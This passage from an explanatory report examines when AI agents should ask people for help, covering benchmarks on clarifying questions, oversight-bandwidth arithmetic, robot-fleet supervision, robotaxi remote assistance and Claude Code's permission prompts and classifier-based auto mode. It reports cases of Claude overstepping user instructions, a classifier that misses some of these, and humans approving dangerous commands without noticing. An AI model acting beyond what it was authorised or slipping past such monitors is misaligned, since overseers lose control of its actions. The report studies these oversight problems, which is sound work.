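| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal helped nearly as much after a tenth of the work as at the start, but hardly helped after half of it. If the assistant doesn't know whether the manager wants a lower price or faster delivery from a supplier, it should find out before making an offer. It may be able to wait longer to ask which price list to use.

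The steep fall comes from only 18 combinations of task and model, and it didn't appear everywhere. On software repairs, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the expected work still solved 71% of the tasks, compared with 46% when they never learned it. On simulated office work, agents failed so often, even with full information, that timing made little visible difference.

Gulati and colleagues then ran three models through 100 sessions each of the office work and let them decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

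GPT-5.2 may well have asked for clarification in too few sessions, although the paper calls it an "over-clarifier". Every session lacked some information, and GPT-5.2 asked nothing in 48 of 100, though some of the gaps were harmless. It did ask repeatedly within a session, and it completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More questions didn't bring more success, but the models differ in too many other ways to show that the questions caused the failures.

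### Asking people who give poor answers

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 74 tasks in a web browser, such as comparing products or booking a trip. A language model played customers of varying age, expertise and patience, who rephrased each task in their own words and often left something out. The agent could ask up to five questions per task.

GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 54% of the tasks that required an action and in 23% of those that only required information. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 49% and 12%, and Grok 4.6 in 3% and 1%. The almost twentyfold difference between models of the same year suggests that how often a model asks depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

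Across all models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the customer had left out. For GPT-6 Astra, which asked the most questions, it was 15%. Just over half of all questions were about something the customer had already stated. But the 24% understates how many questions were warranted, because some customers had asked to review the work before the agent took the final step. Agents usually asked these customers a question, mostly to get their confirmation.

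Li and colleagues found that requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its performance. The share of rephrased tasks on which it asked a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change within the margin of error. On action tasks with the complete original instructions, its success rate fell from 58% to 47% because the simulated customer answered the unnecessary questions with new demands.

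The simulated customers were generally poor sources of help. Of their answers, 78% added details that were not in the task, and 9% conflicted with it. In one case, an agent asked which year the customer meant. Each of the four customers said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The attempt with the original instructions, in which the agent asked nothing, succeeded.

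A real manager can misremember a contract or invent a preference on the spot. HiL-Bench's tool returns either the exact answer or none, so it never gives a wrong one. The theorems also rule out wrong answers, because they judge the agent by what the mentor would have done, and the mentor can't be wrong about its own policy. An agent that asks less after several bad answers may be behaving sensibly, but recall and precision wouldn't show this unless somebody also checked the answers.

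### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

In everyday use, nobody knows which questions an agent should have asked, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. The largest source is Anthropic's study of how people work with Claude Code, which found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of those stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 12% it needed a password or some other form of access. An agent that knew more about the user's wishes might not need to ask about approaches, but it would still have to ask for access.

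The study compared different tasks in the same period and found that Claude Code asks more often on complex ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Data from a single point in time can't show whether agents are asking questions less often. Suppose one model asks on 5% of simple tasks and 12% of complex ones, and its successor asks on 3% and 8%. If complex tasks grow from a fifth of the work to four-fifths, the overall rate rises from 6.4% to 7.0%, even though the new model asks less often on both kinds of task. Measuring the trend requires comparing successive models on tasks of equal difficulty, as HiL-Bench does.

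The study tracks the length of Claude Code's turns over time. A *turn* lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and changes to the product probably contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

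In a longer turn, the agent makes more decisions in a row without human input, so it asks fewer questions per decision even if it asks just as many per task. A longer turn doesn't show that the agent needed less help, because a turn also grows longer when the agent should have asked a question and didn't.

Figures from Anthropic's staff are more informative because they include success rates. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. If the agent had merely stopped asking needed questions, its success rate would probably have fallen. But these are interventions by people rather than questions from the agent, and the staff may have become better at giving instructions.

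User interruptions are partial evidence of whether agents ask when they should. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9%, even though they more often let it act without approving each step. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the agent's work and step in when something goes wrong. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, some of which the agent could presumably have asked for.

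A manager could use the same evidence to judge whether an assistant asks when it should. An assistant that starts asking fewer questions has probably learned something if the manager also corrects it less often, but is probably missing questions it should ask if the manager corrects it more often. This works only if the manager checks what the assistant did. In Li and colleagues' experiment, simulated customers read the agent's final message and judged that 56% of the failed action tasks were done, partly because some had asked the agent to stop before the last step. The figure fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the website.

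## How many questions people can answer

Someone has to answer an assistant's questions, even if it asks only the right ones. Answering one assistant may take up little of the manager's day, but a thousand assistants asking at the same rate could overwhelm a whole department. *Oversight bandwidth* is the number of questions that the available people can answer well in a given time. A firm can add agents by starting more copies of a program, but to raise its oversight bandwidth it has to hire people or make each question quicker to answer.

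### Thirty people for a thousand agents

Suppose N agents each make d decisions an hour and ask about a share q of them, and each answer takes m minutes. S people have 60S working minutes in an hour, so they can keep up only if

$$N \cdot d \cdot q \cdot m \le 60\,S.$$

If 1,000 agents each make 60 decisions an hour and ask for help with 1% of them, and each answer takes 3 minutes, the questions create 1,800 minutes of work every hour, which would fully occupy 30 people. If the agents work around the clock and each person works 40 hours a week, the firm needs 126 employees to keep 30 on duty.

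If the firm grows to 10,000 agents and keeps the same staff, the query rate has to fall to 0.1%. If each agent also becomes ten times faster, the rate has to fall to 0.01%. The query rate therefore has to fall at least as fast as the total number of decisions per hour rises, so a rate that tends to zero can still be too high.

In practice, 30 people couldn't cope even with the original load, because questions don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, one person answers one question at a time, questions arrive at random, and the time per answer varies randomly around its average. If the person is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average time from asking a question to getting the answer is m/(1 − ρ). The table gives this time for 3-minute answers, and the time when 30 people share one queue:

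| Share of time people are busy | One person | 30 people sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour | 4.4 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 12 minutes |

If people are busy 100% of the time, both queues grow without limit. Below that, a large team can stay busy without keeping agents waiting long, but only if anyone on the team can answer any question. If only the manager who negotiated a contract knows what a clause was for, the assistant has to wait for that one person, as in the first column.

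### When agents share answers

A larger fleet needn't ask proportionally more questions if each answer teaches every agent. Cohen and colleagues proved a bound on their imitator's questions that grows as $T^{2/3}$, where T is the number of decisions. The bound covers a single agent, but suppose a fleet that shares answers behaves the same way, asking $cT^{2/3}$ questions over T decisions by all its agents together, for some constant c. A thousand agents that share answers would then ask a tenth as many questions as a thousand that learn separately.

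A fixed staff can answer at most some number K of questions per hour, or Kt in t hours. It can keep up only if

$$cX^{2/3} \le Kt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X \le \left(\frac{Kt}{c}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The total number of decisions can therefore grow no faster than $t^{3/2}$. Since that total rises at a rate set by the number of agents, the number of agents can grow no faster than $t^{1/2}$, the square root of time, in the long run. If the staff can just support 1,000 agents after one year, they can support 2,000 after four years and 10,000 after a hundred.

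If the fleet instead doubles every year, questions per hour rise by about 59% a year. After ten years, the firm has about 1,000 times as many agents and needs about 100 times as many people to answer their questions. It still can't find enough staff, even though agents ask 90% fewer questions per decision, as the theory predicts.

How fast a fleet can grow with a fixed staff depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponents in Plaut and colleagues' second paper, the number of agents could grow only as $t^{1/(2n+1)}$, where t is the fleet's age and n is the number of dimensions. If the fleet's age increased a hundredfold, its size could increase 4.6-fold with one dimension and by 25% with ten. If the total number of questions instead grew only as the logarithm of X, a fixed staff could keep up indefinitely with a fleet that doubled every year. If the frontier keeps moving, so that a constant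 share of decisions needs an answer, a fixed staff can support only a fixed number of agents.

This calculation ignores two limits on sharing answers. While a person spends three minutes on one question, 1,000 agents make another 3,000 decisions, and several may ask the same thing before the first answer arrives. Sharing also works less well when staff disagree. If two managers treat late deliveries differently, their pooled answers are inconsistent, and the agents need more of them.

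### Fleets of robots that learn together

Roboticists have tested shared learning on a small scale. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 robots that shared one policy and had 10 supervisors. Their method sends free supervisors first to robots that are stuck, then to those most uncertain about what to do, then to those most likely to get stuck. Each time a supervisor steers a robot, the shared policy learns from it. The fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision as with other ways of allocating supervisors, and this ratio rose during the runs.

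However, the simulated supervisors were programs that could switch between robots without delay. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the method's advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, so a robot can be uncertain about the choice without needing help. Sekhari and colleagues' learner can waste questions on choices between almost equally good moves for the same reason.

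*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets real robots call for help. A detector compares each robot's progress with recorded demonstrations. If the two differ too much, the robot's request joins a queue for the next free operator. After two rounds of retraining on the operators' corrections, the human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a method that needs a person to watch all the time. This decline came from experience on the same tasks, and because the detector relies on demonstrations, it doesn't naturally extend to new tasks. Some failures persisted after retraining because the robot misjudged how a mug was turned, which corrections to its movements couldn't fully fix.

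An operator who intervenes less often doesn't always have more time for other tasks. In *Mulligan* (2026), the share of time that robots spent under human control generally declined from one round of training to the next, but an operator still supervised every run in which the robots collected data.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes further and uses no new corrections once experts have trained the initial policy. Up to 96 robots pool records of their own work. When a run fails, the method finds similar moments in successful runs and trains the shared policy more heavily on what the robots did there. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still labelled every run as a success or a failure and reset the scene. That work grows with the number of runs, so the staffing limit still applies, though each label probably takes less time than a correction. The method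 also needs failures to learn from, and the firm can't undo the effect of a bad letter on a client.

### How many agents one person can follow

The capacity formula assumes that an answer takes the same time however many agents a person serves. Researchers who study how people control robots have questioned this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define *fan-out* as the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once:

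$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction effort}}{\text{interaction effort}}.$$

Neglect time is how long a robot stays useful without attention, and interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to deal with it. An assistant that works for 100 minutes between questions and then takes 3 minutes of the manager's time has a fan-out of about 34, close to the 33 agents per person in the staffing example.

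Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two quantities affect each other. A person managing more robots has to remember more about what each one is doing, so each interaction takes more effort. They also note that a designer can raise neglect time by making the robot slower. Similarly, an assistant that handles letters at half the speed asks half as many questions per hour, which doesn't benefit the firm.

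Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with people who steered simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, and the experimenters measured how many were active at once on average:

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Easier mazes | Harder mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.84 | 1.46 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 3.36 | 2.94 |
| Plans a route around it | 9.09 | 5.11 |

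Harder mazes lowered fan-out for every type of robot, most of all for the best one. But the best robots in the harder mazes still had almost three times the fan-out of the simplest robots in the easier ones, so in this experiment greater capability more than made up for harder work. The difference in maze difficulty was only moderate, though. People also decided for themselves when to step in, so the experiment measured how much attention the robots needed, not how often they asked for help.

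Another test supports the warning about memory. When Olsen and Wood slowed down the robots that bounce off obstacles, people kept 4.4 of them active instead of 1.6, and the estimated effort per interaction rose by 39%. This pattern didn't appear with the simplest robots. If the time the firm's staff spend on each answer also rose by 39%, a 3-minute answer would take more than 4 minutes, and the firm would need 42 people instead of 30.

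### Robotaxis that call for advice

Robotaxi companies already answer questions from large fleets. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The assistants respond when a car requests information and don't watch the cars continuously. These requests are much like queries, except that the car can reject the advice.

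Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 rides in that time, so the average ride can use at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. If the average request took one minute, the cars would make fewer than two requests per ride. The true number could be far lower, since the assistants are presumably not always busy.

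Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their self-driving cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the rate, or tell whether Waymo's cars now ask for help less often or the company has hired more assistants as its fleet grew.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Hiring abroad gives the company more people to choose from, but Senator Markey's office objects that these assistants need only a local driving licence and may not know American road rules. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company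 had told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Several companies design their cars to stop somewhere safe, usually at the side of the road, if they can't reach a human assistant in time. A late answer then causes a delay instead of a crash. The firm's AI assistant can likewise hold a letter until someone answers, but a client with an urgent problem may not wait.

### Approvals that people stop reading

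Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Unlike queries, these prompts come from a fixed rule, whether or not the model is unsure. The person also only accepts or rejects the proposed action, whereas a mentor chooses the action. As long as the rule stays the same, the agent triggers more prompts as it takes more actions, and they don't become rarer as it learns.

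Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and that people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To test attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

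The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a manager whose clients are at stake. But the results suggest that the capacity formula can overestimate how many questions people can answer. Managers can always clear a long queue by reading less, so they may appear to keep up while their answers lose most of their value. Oversight bandwidth should count only the questions that people answer well.

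Anthropic responded by taking people out of most approvals. In *auto mode*, a separate AI classifier checks each action that might do harm and blocks it if it seems dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team subscriptions on 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

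That result comes from the company that makes the product, and the commands were meant to be obvious. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Ways to ask people less

*Batching* questions saves the time a person spends switching between cases. If each answer takes three minutes, and one of those is spent recalling the case, ten questions about the same contract take 30 minutes when asked separately and 21 minutes when asked together. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although this may be because a plan contains more to disagree with.

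Batching delays answers, and Gulati and colleagues found that a late answer can lose most of its value. Approving a plan in advance avoids that delay, but it can't cover problems the agent discovers later, such as most of the gaps in HiL-Bench.

AI mentors could answer many more questions than people can. If an AI mentor settled nine questions in ten, the firm would need 3 people instead of 30. With shared answers and the $X^{2/3}$ assumption, 30 people could eventually support about 32 times as many agents as they could without it, because the fleet's extra experience would also lower its query rate. The number of agents could still grow only in proportion to the square root of time.

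An AI reviewer could also help people concentrate by reducing the number of actions they have to read. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. With auto mode's 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary actions, the classifier would flag 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person who read only the flagged actions would see fewer than 500, and about one in six would be dangerous. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them. Auto mode itself sends few blocked actions to a person. Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the system hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

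The main problem with AI mentors is that they can lack information about what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Similarly, an AI mentor may identify cancelling an order as risky but have no information about whether the manager wants it cancelled. Regret is measured against the mentor, so an assistant could have zero regret and still lose the firm's largest client if the AI mentor would have lost it too.

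*Asking only when the stakes are high* saves less of people's time than it might seem to. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy classed 0.8% of actions as irreversible. If the 1,000 agents asked only about those actions, they would still occupy 24 people. The agents would also have to recognise high stakes, and the agents Liu and colleagues tested weren't more careful when more was at stake. Small risks can also add up to near-certain disaster, as they do in the setting of Plaut and colleagues' negative result.

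### Doing nothing instead of asking

An agent could also decline to act on unfamiliar cases. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study an agent with no mentor. For each letter, it either follows a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The expected reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between letters. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile for one completely familiar kind of letter. It sees a reward only when it acts, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

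The algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of ln T from the familiar letter and abstains beyond it. It divides the space inside into small bins and acts in each one until the results there show, with high confidence, that acting does harm. For a million letters, each described by one number, the boundary is at 13.8 and there are about 2,800 bins. The agent still makes mistakes inside the boundary, but the boundary limits how bad they can be.

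Liaw and Plaut prove that if letters come independently from a fixed distribution, expected regret is at most of the order of

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,p,$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and p is the probability that a letter falls beyond the boundary. The first term comes from learning inside the boundary, and the second from opportunities the agent gives up outside it. For any fixed distribution, p tends to zero as the boundary moves outward, so regret is sublinear.

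Like the bound for agents that ask for help, this one is uninformative at realistic scales. An agent that always abstained would have regret of at most T, but if L + σ² is 1 and constants are ignored, the bound's first term alone exceeds T until there have been about 25 million letters in one dimension, or about $10^{390}$ in ten.

The method provably fails when every letter is far from anything familiar. Suppose all 1,000 letters lie at a distance of 1,000 and L is 1. In one world, acting always earns 1, and in another, acting on any of these letters loses 999. The agent can find out which world it is in only by acting. If it acts even once, it may lose 999, and if it never acts, it may miss out on 1,000 in total. Choosing at random doesn't help. Liaw and Plaut show that when T letters all lie at a distance of T, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and conclude that such an agent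 has no choice but to abstain every time.

An assistant whose work keeps moving away from what it knows is in a similar position. If ignoring a letter is harmless, the assistant can avoid doing harm by abstaining, but it will never do the new work. In the example, a mentor who knew which world it was could settle all 1,000 letters with one answer.
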